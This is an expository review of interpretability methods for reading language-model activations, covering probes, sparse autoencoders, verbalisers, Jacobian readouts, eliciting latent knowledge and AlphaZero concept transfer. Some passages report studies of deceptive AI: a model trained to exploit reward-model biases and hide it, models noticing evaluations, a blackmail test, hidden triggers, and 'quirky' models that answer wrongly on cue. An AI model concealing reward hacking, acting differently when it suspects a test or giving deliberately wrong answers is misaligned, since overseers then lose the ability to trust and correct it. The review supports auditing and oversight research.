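One study trained an SAE with 50,000 latents on a middle layer of the language model OpenLLaMA-3B. It then trained a second network to predict the SAE's error from the latents, using both linear terms and products of latents. This reduced the error by 23%, but the linear terms provided 95.5% of the correction and the products only 4.5%.

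The large linear share doesn't support the proposal. A linear term adds a vector wᵢ for each unit of latent i, which is equivalent to replacing the dictionary direction gᵢ with gᵢ + wᵢ. An SAE could have learned that direction itself. The improvement therefore suggests that the original SAE was poorly fitted, perhaps because it was trained on relatively little text, and not that it lacked a new kind of term.

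Training everything together reduced the reconstruction error by 41%, but this result has the same problem. Claflin also measured how much the language model's predictions changed when he replaced its activations with reconstructions. The linear terms alone reduced this change by 50.9%, and the products alone by 8.6%. Using both reduced it by 51.9%, one percentage point more than the linear terms alone.

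He did find weak evidence of a real interaction, from one unit in one model. Of 7,500 candidate units he extracted from the products, he picked the one that responded most strongly to combinations of formal or casual style with emotional or neutral content. Changing this unit affected the four matching groups of words in a way that separate effects of style and emotion couldn't explain (p = 0.027).

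An ordinary SAE can represent a combination without products by giving the combination its own latent, as in Bricken and colleagues' latent for "the" in mathematical writing. The choice between a product and an extra latent matters more to a person reading the dictionary than it does for reconstruction, because a list of separate latents doesn't show that "joyful surprise" and "anxious surprise" share a part.

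### Each design assumes a shape

Some of these failures come from the SAE itself. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur et al., 2025) argues that every SAE design builds in an assumption about the geometry of concepts, and Bhalla and colleagues take up this argument.

The linear assumption is mainly in the encoder. With a ReLU, a latent is active when w·h + b is positive, meaning that the activation h lies on one side of a flat boundary. Such a latent suits a concept that a flat boundary can separate from everything else. TopK instead activates the k latents with the largest values. If the encoder has no bias terms, doubling an activation doubles every latent's value and leaves their ranking unchanged, so which latents are active depends only on the activation's direction.

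Bhalla and colleagues visualised these assumptions by sampling points around the days of the week and colouring each point by its strongest latent. The TopK SAE separated the days by angle, while the SAE with a sparsity penalty separated them by flat boundaries. By the same reasoning, a TopK SAE trained on an onion representation would activate the same latent for "a" in the first and second positions. Only the latent's strength would differ, so a person who read just its label would miss the difference.

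A more radical design treats concepts as points instead of directions. Its dictionary is a set of landmarks, and it rebuilds each activation as a weighted average of a few nearby ones, with weights that add up to 1. This seems well suited to a single curve, since the landmarks can follow its bends, but it works badly when several concepts are present at once. If an activation is the sum of a day and a month, each landmark must stand for a particular combination, so covering them all takes 7 × 12 = 84 landmarks, whereas directions need at most 7 + 12 = 19 latents. Bhalla and colleagues prove that such landmarks generally can't lie close to either of the separate manifolds, so they prefer directions despite the problem of dilution.

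A researcher who knew the shape of each concept's representation could choose the right SAE design for it. But SAEs are most useful when nobody knows which concepts a model has, let alone the shapes of their representations.

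## Would a nonlinear translator do better?

A neural network used as a probe can learn to follow a curve or multiply two directions, so researchers don't need to know about these structures in advance. But the more a probe can compute, the harder it is to tell whether it found a concept in the model or computed the concept itself. In the Othello dispute, the nonlinear probes were accurate but had probably computed the colours of the discs themselves.

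### Control tasks

In 2019 Hewitt and Liang proposed *control tasks* to measure how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe itself. Suppose a probe has to label each word in a text as a noun, a verb or another part of speech. The control task keeps the same words but gives each one a random label, so that "dog" might always be a 3 and "table" always a 7. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them. If it does well on the control task, it may have memorised the real labels too.

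For example, a linear probe might score 95% on the real task and 60% on the control task, while a nonlinear probe scores 97% and 90%. The nonlinear probe is slightly more accurate, but the gap between its two scores is 7 points instead of 35, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about the model's representations.

Control tasks detect memorising better than calculation. A small nonlinear probe can multiply the values along two directions to get the colour of an Othello disc, yet be far too small to memorise thousands of random labels. It would pass the test even though the probe, rather than the model, did the multiplication.

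Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, recall other proposals, such as reporting a probe's accuracy together with its complexity, and say that researchers never settled the matter. Many turned to interventions instead, expecting that an edit which changes a model's behaviour as predicted must act on something the model really uses. Sutter and colleagues show that this test can fail in the same way as probing if the map is flexible enough.

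### Maps that fit any algorithm

The method they examine tests whether a network follows a given algorithm. Take the text "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". An algorithm could first record whether the giver is the first or the second person named, and then output the other name. To test whether a network does this, researchers take a second text in which Juana is the giver, and proceed as follows:

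1. Run the network on both texts and record the activations h and h′ at one layer.
2. Apply an invertible map φ to both. Some coordinates of the result are supposed to hold the giver's place in the order.
3. Replace those coordinates of φ(h) with the ones from φ(h′), and apply φ⁻¹ to get an edited activation.
4. Run the remaining layers. The edit succeeds if the network now answers "Kristi", as the algorithm would.

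Training adjusts φ so that as many of these edits as possible succeed. If φ is a rotation, the edit replaces the contents of a linear subspace, as in the experiments on the circle of days.

Sutter and colleagues prove that without a limit on φ, a network that solves a task passes the test for any algorithm that solves it, because some φ makes every such edit succeed. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations, and that at each layer some activation leads to each possible answer. The network must also have enough neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, and the possible inputs must be countable, as texts are.

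The result holds because φ can work like a lookup table. Each activation belongs to only one input, so φ can identify the input, and φ⁻¹ can return any activation that makes the later layers give the answer the algorithm requires. The algorithm then runs inside φ, and the network only has to output the answer. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find such a map, so the paper also tests this experimentally. In one task, a network receives two pairs of vectors and outputs whether the vectors match in both pairs or in neither. With linear maps, the share of successful edits fell substantially in the third layer, while nonlinear maps worked almost perfectly in every layer. Nonlinear maps also worked more than 80% of the time on networks with random weights. For a third algorithm, which only copies the first vector before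 computing the answer, the success rate stayed near 50% with every map. Further tests suggested that the nonlinear map was too small for this algorithm.

Sutter and colleagues got more striking results with language models, using the task with two names on Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters. Nonlinear maps made every edit succeed in models with random weights, which can't do the task. In the 410-million-parameter model, which began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, an eight-layer φ was nearly perfect throughout training. The success of linear maps rose roughly as the model's accuracy did.

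The nonlinear maps did badly on test texts that had no names in common with the training texts. They had learned something about particular names instead of finding a general representation of who was giving. Earlier test texts had also been new, but they contained names from the training texts, so holding out examples at random was not a strict enough check.

### Linearity as a constraint

This gives researchers a reason to use linear maps even if they doubt that networks represent everything linearly. If any map is allowed, some map will find almost any concept in any network that keeps its inputs distinct, so success is little evidence about how the network represents the concept. Finding the concept with a rotation is more informative because it can fail, as it did for the untrained language models.

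Lee and colleagues separate papers that test linearity from papers that assume it to justify a tool such as a probe, an SAE or a steering vector. The second group is the largest in their survey. They ask what would happen to such work if the linearity hypothesis were false. A successful linear translation would still be evidence about that concept in that model, but a failed one would be as ambiguous as the failure of the first linear probes for Othello.

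Linearity is one possible restriction on the translator, and it isn't always strict enough. Linear probes can read quantities from wide random networks. Sutter and colleagues also found that a linear φ sometimes succeeded more often than the model solved the task, so φ may have learned part of the task too. They lean towards the linear hypothesis because the success of linear maps tracked the model's progress, but admit they can't justify this formally.

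Some nonlinear maps are also restricted enough to be informative. The onion edit from the previous section uses one vector for each token and a size for each position. It can't store a separate answer for every sequence, so its success is evidence about the network. For a map's success to be informative, researchers have to fix the map's form in advance and test it on cases that a lookup table would fail.

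### Describing activations in words

Language models are among the most flexible translators available, and people can read their output. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses two, which both start as copies of the model under study. The *verbaliser* receives an activation in place of a word vector in its prompt and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The *reconstructor* reads only this text and computes a vector ĥ. The descriptions of Qwen and Gemma latents in the experiment on translating between models came from verbalisers of this kind.

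Training requires no labelled activations. It minimises ‖h − ĥ‖², as in an SAE, but the activation is encoded as text instead of a list of active latents. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning. The verbaliser writes several descriptions of an activation, and training makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both parts on summaries of texts, because a verbaliser that was just a copy of the model had never been given an activation in place of a word and wrote nonsense. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the summaries when prompted to imagine what a language model would be tracking at a given point in the text. After this stage, the reconstructions explained about 30–40% of the variance in the activations, and the main training raised this to 60–80%.

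De Blanc's maps between world-models also had to pass a round-trip test, but passing it doesn't show that the words have their ordinary meanings. If the verbaliser wrote "cat" for every activation about dogs and "dog" for every one about cats, and the reconstructor learned the same swap, the reconstruction error would be no larger. The initial summaries and a penalty for drifting too far from the initial verbaliser both tie the words to their ordinary meanings. In early runs without the summaries, the text sometimes became garbled even as the reconstructions improved.

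To check the descriptions for a private code, the researchers paraphrased them, shuffled their paragraphs or translated them into French before giving them to the reconstructor. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so they don't depend much on exact wording. These tests could miss a consistent swap of meanings, but comparing the descriptions with the original text would reveal it.

### What the descriptions found

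An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language of the eventual answer long before the model wrote any of it, and almost never mentioned other foreign languages. This led the researchers to suspect, and then find, training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. It is hard to think of labelled examples that anyone would have collected in advance to find this problem.

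The researchers also edited descriptions to change the model's behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 normally ends the "grab it" couplet with "rabbit", like the model that Lindsey and colleagues studied. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" throughout the description, along with related words, ran the reconstructor on both versions, and added the difference between the two vectors to the activation. When the edit was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the edit worked only about half the time, and replacing the whole activation with the reconstructed one had no effect.

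The researchers also checked whether a model represents its situation as a test without saying so. They sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if any of the 50 descriptions referred to an evaluation. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), this happened on 26% of the problems in a well-known coding benchmark and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. Rewriting the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged. The rates are useful for comparisons but not as absolute measurements. In a test of whether Claude would resort to blackmail, the method detected suspicion less often than the model stated it in its own text, partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long answer.

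For the most demanding evaluation, an audit, the researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented Oxford study of biases in *reward models*, which score answers during training. They then taught it to exploit many of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal that it was doing so. An AI auditor had to find the reason for the odd behaviour without seeing the training data. It succeeded 12–15% of the time with the verbaliser and less than 3% with other tools. SAEs provided a latent for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea of exploiting reward models.

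It is less clear that the winning descriptions translated the activations. The verbaliser started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its own weights contained knowledge of the invented study, and it could have recalled the study after only a hint from the activation. But the activation did matter, because a verbaliser trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models. An auditor may not care where the information came from, but the source matters when asking what a particular activation represents. The researchers had also added a clause to the grading rules to credit evidence from a model's internals, because they thought earlier rules undervalued it.

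### How invented descriptions show up

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions often make false claims, and that the rate stayed about the same throughout training. In the couplet example, one description quoted a sentence about painting in a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the prompt. They had another model extract claims about the input from many descriptions and check them against the text, which revealed three patterns:

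- Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations. For a text on Korean historical records, the verbaliser got the subject right but named a source that the text didn't mention.
- Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.
- Deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, though this was too noisy to judge individual claims reliably.

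These patterns help readers decide what to trust, but they come from claims about the input, which anyone can check. Claims about what the model is planning cannot be checked this way, and their errors might follow the same patterns or quite different ones.

Such claims need separate evidence. In one case, researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492, but the model reported the correct answer, 491. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool. The researchers then used a method with a different source of error, tracing which SAE latents had contributed to the answer. This supported the hypothesis, since a latent for numbers ending in 91 was already active on the original problem.

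### Answering questions about activations

Other researchers train a language model to answer questions about an activation. These models, which Karvonen and colleagues call *activation oracles*, learn from examples with known answers. In a dataset by Pan and colleagues, for instance, an assistant receives an instruction to bring up a particular subject. The training example pairs an activation from the conversation with a question about the assistant's behaviour, and the answer comes from the instruction.

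The training signal is therefore closer to a linear probe's than to an autoencoder's. It directly rewards correct answers, but it is available only where people already know what the activation should contain. For other questions, the user has to hope that the translator's skill carries over.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built such models from their verbalisers, using Pan's data. These models answered questions better than a model trained on the questions alone. But first training a model to reproduce the last 1 to 50 tokens before an activation was simpler and often worked about as well. With two or three million of these examples, the model sometimes reproduced the text instead of answering the question.

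Scores rose or fell by up to 10% when the researchers slightly reworded a question. The models also confidently invented answers. Given an activation from a conversation about bypassing electronic locks, the model explained it with an unrelated story about memorable brand names. Rewording a question reveals some of these errors, but any question hints at a plausible answer. If someone asks whether an activation represents the user as Russian, "yes" may be only a good guess, so an unprompted description that mentions Russian is better evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained on one narrow dataset, so broader training might make the models less sensitive to wording and less prone to inventing answers.

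### Words the model is ready to produce

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) describes a method between a linear probe and a verbaliser. It uses a matrix to produce words. The method uses the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that Hernandez and colleagues used to approximate single relations between facts. Gurnee and colleagues measured how a small change in a middle-layer activation affects the last layer at the same token and every later token, then averaged the results over a thousand texts to get one matrix J for each layer.

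The last layer turns activations into scores for tokens with the output vectors u_y, so the score of token y is

u_y·(Jh) = (Jᵀu_y)·h,

apart from a rescaling. Each token therefore has its own direction, Jᵀu_y, in the middle layer. Sorting the scores gives a list of words that the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to write now or later. No one has to label examples or train a translator, because the model's own vocabulary supplies the names.

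Averaging matters because an activation's effect in one text mixes the concept with its use in that text. An older method also fits a matrix for each layer, but trains it to predict the model's output. That matrix tends to give the final answer and skip the intermediate steps, so even a linear map can miss what a layer represents if it is trained on the wrong objective.

The readout is linear, but the *J-space*, as Gurnee and colleagues call this set of activations, isn't a linear subspace. There are more tokens than dimensions, so sums of the token directions could produce every possible activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only sums of a few directions, usually at most 25, with no negative coefficients. The total of two such sums may need as many as 50 directions, so it can fall outside the J-space. Finding which tokens make up an activation requires a search, as in sparse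 coding.

The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the activations, but has a large effect on what the model reports. In one test, the model had to choose and name an item from a category, such as sports. The researchers built a vector for each concept without using J, split it into its J-space part and the rest, and swapped one concept for another using each part separately. The new item was among the model's top five answers 59% of the time when they swapped the J-space part and 5% of the time when they swapped the rest, although the rest held about 93% of the variance.

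The words also include intermediate steps that the model never writes. When the model is given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", "spider" appears in the middle layers. Swapping the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction changes the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, these swaps produced the expected answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

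Exchanging the intermediate concepts worked best in earlier layers than exchanging the answers did, so the model seems to use "spider" before it has computed the answer "8". This is evidence against the objection that the direction for "spider" might already contain some of the answer.

In a further test that bears directly on Sutter's problem, Gurnee and colleagues made the same exchange, such as France for China, in questions about capitals, languages and continents. We wouldn't expect a lookup table fitted to one question to work on the others. The exchange succeeded in 76 of 192 trials covering countries, months, animals and numbers, and in 101 at double strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. This is good evidence that some directions represent a concept in many different computations, though far from all do so reliably.

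The method also misses concepts that the model is using. When the model read a Spanish passage, exchanging "Spanish" for "French" changed its answers to questions about the language and about a famous author in that language, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. In another test, the model broke lines at about the right length, but numbers appeared in the readout only when the model was asked for the length. Evidently, the model's representations of language and length guide its writing without passing through these words, so a word's absence from the readout doesn't show that the model lacks the concept. The readout is also mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and its basic form can't name a concept that takes more than one token.

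### What each translator can and cannot find

| Translator | Assumes | Can express | How errors show | Finds concepts nobody asked about? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | A matrix can read the concept | Concepts chosen in advance | Wrong predictions on labelled examples | No |
| SAE | Activations are sparse sums of directions | Strengths of latents that someone must name | Poor reconstructions, labels that fail on new texts | Yes, if they have latents |
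| Averaged Jacobian | A concept has a similar effect on words in many texts | A ranked list of tokens | Exchanges that don't change the answer as expected | Yes, if a token names them |
| Verbaliser | A short text can carry most of an activation | Almost anything people can put into words | False claims about the input, failed independent tests | Yes |
| Question-answering model | Skill on known answers carries over | Answers to any question | Answers that change with the wording | Only if a question happens to prompt them |

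The verbaliser has the widest range because it can combine concepts in a sentence, including the relations that a weighted sum leaves out, and may be able to read information that a model stores nonlinearly. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour may be unable to put the trigger into words, even where other methods can detect it. A description also doesn't show the geometry of a representation, such as the circle formed by the days of the week.

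The verbaliser's errors are harder to see than a probe's. A probe that is wrong on 20% of labelled examples has a known error rate for that kind of input, whereas a false description reads as well as a true one. The verbaliser can also add inferences that aren't in the activation. If an activation represented only vodka and unusual English, the verbaliser might describe the user as Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think it has less opportunity to do this than a model that reads the whole conversation, because it receives a single activation, but they can't rule it out. Good reconstructions don't rule it out either, since the reconstructor could learn to turn "Russian user" back into an activation that represents vodka and unusual English.

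A verbaliser also needs much more compute than a probe. It writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token is impractical for texts longer than about ten thousand tokens. Training one for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors, not counting the initial training on summaries. A probe needs only one dot product per token, so it can monitor everything a model writes.

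A nonlinear translator is therefore better for suggesting what an activation might represent, and a linear one is better for checking the suggestion. If a verbaliser's descriptions repeatedly include that the user is Russian, researchers can collect conversations with and without Russian users, fit a linear probe, and test it on new conversations. If the probe fails, the description may have been wrong or the representation may be nonlinear, and researchers can't tell which from a more flexible probe alone.

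## Does the translation hold for concepts that people lack or cannot check?

Testing a linear probe requires cases that people can label correctly. Translation would be most valuable for cases they can't label correctly, either because the model knows more than they do or because it uses a concept that no person has.

### Two translators with the same training score

In 2021 Christiano, Cotra and Xu of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) named this problem *eliciting latent knowledge*. ARC describes its core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a person's. In the standard example, a camera films a diamond in a vault. One network, the predictor, predicts what the camera will show if someone carries out a given plan. A second network, the reporter, takes the predictor's activations as input and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" People train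 the reporter on cases where they are confident of the answer.

The reporter might become a direct translator, which reports what the predictor represents, or a human simulator, which reports what a person would conclude from the video.

| What happens | What the video shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in the vault | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | Empty vault | No | No |
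| A thief takes it and fakes the video | Diamond | No | Yes |

The human simulator and the direct translator give different answers only in the last case, which people can't label correctly because the video fools them. If such a case gets into the training data, its label will be "yes", and the human simulator will score higher than the direct translator.

*ELK prize results*, ARC's report on its contest for solutions, describes a strategy based on pairs of worlds with identical videos, one with the diamond safe and one with it stolen. A human simulator must give the same answers in both worlds, so the strategy rewards reporters whose answers depend on what is really happening. But it would also reward a reporter whose answers depended on an irrelevant hidden detail, such as the thief's choice of tools, because those answers would differ between the two worlds too.

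### Is the direct translator simpler?

A penalty on complexity would lead training to the direct translator if it were simpler than the human simulator. There is good reason to expect that it is simpler. The predictor has already computed where the diamond is, so a direct translator only has to look it up, whereas a human simulator also has to reproduce how people interpret videos.

But the reporter may find it hard to look up the answer. If the predictor represents the vault as a mass of molecules, the reporter has to work out which of them make up the diamond, even if it understands the question well. The more the predictor's ontology differs from ours, the larger the mapping between them becomes, while a model of how people interpret videos stays the same size.

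Defenders of simplicity reply that a fairly short description of the direct translator must exist, because a list of correct answers to questions beyond human ability, such as whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, would rule out the human simulator. However, a short description can specify an enormous calculation. Training searches for a network that carries out the calculation, and that network may be large.

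A linear reporter only computes a dot product, which can't simulate a person, so it can act as a human simulator only if the predictor already represents what a person would conclude. Language models probably do represent this, since they learn to predict what people write, and people write "tree" about whatever looks like a tree to them. If so, the direct translator and the human simulator are both vectors with the same number of weights, and neither is simpler by that measure.

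A penalty on large weights can still favour one of them. Let r be 1 if the diamond is in the vault and 0 otherwise, let v be 1 if the video shows a diamond and 0 otherwise, and suppose the activation is h = (r, 3v). In training, r always equals v, so every probe whose weights satisfy w₁ + 3w₂ = 1 is perfect. The direct translator is (1, 0) and the human simulator is (0, 1/3). The probe with the smallest sum of squared weights is (0.1, 0.3). If a thief fakes the video, then r = 0 and v = 1, and this probe gives 0.9, which is almost a "yes". If the activation were (3r, v) instead, the same penalty would produce a probe that gives 0.1 for the faked video. The penalty therefore favours whatever the model represents more strongly, which may not be the truth.

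Requiring the probe to be linear can even rule out the direct translator. If the model represents the diamond's location nonlinearly but has a linear direction for what people would conclude, the best linear probe will be the human simulator.

### Many interpretations fit the same answers

Even if we could guarantee that the reporter translates instead of simulating, it might translate wrongly. We can treat people's answers as a set of sentences and the reporter as an interpretation, which assigns each word to some part of the predictor. Training selects an interpretation that makes the sentences true, but there are usually many. One might assign "diamond" to the predictor's representation of eggs, if diamonds and eggs happened to vary together in the training data. Gödel's completeness theorem implies that every consistent set of sentences in first-order logic is true under some interpretation,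 and logicians have procedures for constructing one. Making people's answers true is therefore too easy a test of a translation, much as Sutter and colleagues found that an unrestricted map can fit almost any algorithm to a network.

A linear map excludes most of these interpretations, but how many depends on the amount of data. In d dimensions, a linear probe with a constant term can fit any labels on d + 1 activations in general position. With 4,096 dimensions, a perfect fit to 4,000 labelled examples is therefore no evidence that the probe has found the right concept. Testing the probe on new examples can reveal an arbitrary fit, but it can't reveal that the probe has found the wrong concept if that concept also coincides with the right one in the new examples, as r and v do whenever nobody tampers with the camera.

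One proposal is to train the reporter to reproduce interpretability experts' explanations of parts of the predictor, large and small, as well as to answer questions. The experts would start while the predictor was still in training, so they could notice when a representation first appeared and follow it as it changed. The aim is for the reporter to convey what the predictor believes, even when that belief is false. If a thief fools both the camera and the predictor, the faithful translation of the predictor's state is that the diamond is safe.

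Some questions also have no settled answer outside familiar cases. Suppose people teach a reporter the concept "healthy" using ordinary dogs, and a robot surgeon then proposes to turn a dog into its mirror image. The dog's organs would all work, but it would starve, because its molecules would also be mirror images and it couldn't digest any food on Earth. A mirror-image diamond, by contrast, is as good as the original. How to extend a concept to such cases depends on what people care about, and their labels for ordinary dogs and diamonds don't contain that information.

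### Models that mislead Bob

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) describes models that can answer a question correctly but sometimes give a wrong answer. The researchers fine-tuned eight open models on each of 12 sets of two-choice questions, which produced 96 "quirky" models. These models learned to answer correctly if the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors if it contained Bob. In addition problems, for example, Bob's answer is "true" if the first digit of the sum is one too high, so a model should label 31 + 24 = 55 "true" for Alice and 31 + 24 = 65 "true" for Bob.

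The researchers trained linear probes on the easiest quarter of the questions, using only prompts with Alice, and tested them on the hardest quarter with Bob. In the training examples, the right answer was also the model's own answer, so a probe could have learned to detect either.

A probe's score is the chance that it rates a true statement above a false one, so guessing scores 0.5. A probe trained on Bob's wrong answers scored 0.53 on average, and one trained on right answers in Alice's prompts scored 0.87. The best probe trained only on Alice's easy questions scored 0.79 on Bob's hard ones, recovering about 75% of the gap between those two scores. It used two activations per question, one for each possible answer. Ordinary logistic regression on a single activation recovered 68%.

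Linear probes could recover the right answers almost as well when the models gave wrong ones. A probe trained on the right answers in Bob's own prompts scored 0.862, compared with 0.867 for Alice's. Most of the shortfall therefore came from choosing the wrong direction rather than from a lack of linear information. Probes usually tracked the right answer in the middle layers but sometimes tracked the model's output in later ones. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer where a probe's score on the kind of questions it was trained on was close to its best at any layer.

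The best method's results varied widely by task. It recovered 92% of the gap for judging whether a review is positive, but only 49% for subtraction and 40% for science questions. Varied phrasing also lowered recovery. For one model, Mistral 7B, the average over all methods fell from 63% to 41% when the questions came in ten or more formats, though the best method still recovered 83%.

Contrast-consistent search is a probing method that needs no labels, so it can be trained on questions that nobody can answer. It looks for a direction that gives a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to one. It recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when trained on all the questions, including the hard ones it was meant for.

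These results are encouraging because they show that a probe can distinguish the truth from what the model is about to write, but they don't test whether the probe is a human simulator. The researchers knew the right answer to every question, so a probe that tracked "what a well-informed person would say" would have scored as well as one that tracked the truth. A better test would use questions that most people get wrong and only the researchers can answer.

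Later work has gone some way toward this. *MechELK* (2026), a method based on SAEs, uses quirky models and TruthfulQA as benchmarks. TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions on which models trained on human text tend to repeat falsehoods. *MechELK* also measures how often a method reports hidden knowledge where there is none, and whether the direction it finds stays the same when the question is paraphrased. Transferring probes to new conditions is also a problem outside language models, as Kutluozen and colleagues found in 2026 when they moved probes from one drawing style to another.

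In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) avoided the need to generalise from easy questions. They trained a model to give hints about a secret word without writing it. The word appeared in neither the training data nor the prompt. They recovered it with an SAE and with the *logit lens*, which applies the model's output vectors to activations from earlier layers. Neither method needed labelled examples, but the secret was an ordinary word that the researchers already knew. They call the result a proof of concept.

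*Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside the model to act as the translator and report what the model knows. This persona has direct access to the model's internal state, while an external probe reads only one layer at a time. But if people train the persona on answers they judge to be right, they again can't tell whether it has learned to report the truth or what they would believe.

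### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

In these experiments, people have the concept and lack only the answer. Concepts that people don't have at all are a harder case, which researchers can study in chess. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and plays better than any person. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that regression can accurately recover many human chess concepts from the program's activations. This is useful evidence about systems that don't learn from human text, though AlphaZero and people share the rules of chess.

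Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. They assumed that each concept is a direction v in activation space and that it explains why AlphaZero prefers one sequence of moves to another. Let zₜ⁺ be the activation after t moves of the preferred sequence and zₜ⁻ the activation after t moves of a worse one. They looked for the v with the smallest total of absolute weights such that

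v·zₜ⁺ ≥ v·zₜ⁻ for every t.

Setting v = 0 satisfies this inequality as written, so in practice one has to require some minimum difference. For concepts that AlphaZero plays to keep low, such as danger to a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality. AlphaZero's own search supplies the comparisons, so nobody has to label anything.

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the study, also tested the method on labeled human concepts. For concepts about which pieces were on the board, the inequalities held for 99% of new examples, often after training on as few as ten examples. For a set of concepts from Stockfish, another chess program, they held for about 76%.

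Many of the vectors represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so the researchers filtered them in two ways:

1. *Teachability.* They took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions that illustrated the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. It had to learn more than it did from random positions in AlphaZero's games. The requirement that the early version agree with the final one on less than 20% of the positions removed 97.6% of the concepts.
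2. *Novelty.* They ran positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's games through the network. They kept a concept only if directions from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct its vector better than the same number of directions from human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

The novelty filter compares games and doesn't measure what players understand, so a concept that grandmasters know well but seldom get to use could also pass it.

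Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve puzzles based on the surviving concepts. After studying AlphaZero's solutions, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. No one told them which concept a puzzle illustrated. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
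| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, they went from 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, did equally well on 3, and did worse on 2.

Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, because the sample is small and the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for strange moves, although the researchers think such experienced players are less susceptible to this. A comparison group of grandmasters who studied random positions from AlphaZero's games would have helped to settle the question. The study included such a comparison only for the early version of AlphaZero.

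The puzzles show how hard these concepts are to put into words. In one, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move weakened the black king's defences just enough for White to sacrifice the queen for a bishop and a knight several moves later. Without that weakness, the sacrifice would lose. In another puzzle for the same concept, a quiet queen move prepares an unusual pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king. The researchers describe the concept roughly as using the opponent's weaknesses for long-term aims, but concede that it isn't clear exactly what the two positions have in common.

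Unlike the report's other examples, this translation expanded the human ontology to include part of AlphaZero's. People learned something from positions selected using the vector, but nobody found an existing human concept that matched it. The linear assumption was good enough for this purpose, although the researchers acknowledge that it may miss concepts that AlphaZero represents nonlinearly.

The method would be less reassuring as a check on a model. The grandmasters learned to agree with AlphaZero, and we can call that an improvement because we know from its results that AlphaZero plays better than they do. If an AI recommended economic policies for reasons nobody understood, experts might similarly learn to predict its recommendations without being able to tell whether the policies were good.

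### When another mind must have the concept

The theorem by Wentworth and Lorell in the first section gives two conditions under which a concept must have a counterpart in another agent's ontology. Both conditions concern how the concept relates to two parts of the world. *Mediation* means that once we know the concept's value, one part gives no further information about the other. *Redundancy* means that either part alone is enough to work out the value. A variable that satisfies both conditions is a *natural latent*.

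For example, suppose Alice and Bob each see two photographs of the same bicycle, which is red or blue. Each photograph is sharp or blurred, independently of the other. Alice's concept is the bicycle's colour. It satisfies redundancy because either photograph shows the colour. It satisfies mediation because, once she knows the colour, she can learn nothing more about the second photograph from the first.

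Bob may think in different terms, but his concepts must account for all the information that the photographs share. That includes the colour, so his concepts must determine it. Suppose instead that Alice's concept were "red and sharp in the first photograph". Bob could use the entire second photograph as his variable, since it contains everything that the two have in common. He couldn't tell from it whether the first photograph is sharp, so Alice's concept would have no counterpart in his ontology. Redundancy is therefore necessary as well as sufficient to guarantee a translation.

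As the first section noted, the translation need not be linear. Bob might record the colour of the bicycle and the sharpness of the first photograph as a single number:

| Bob's number | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Red | Blue | Blue | Red |
| First photograph | Sharp | Sharp | Blurred | Blurred |

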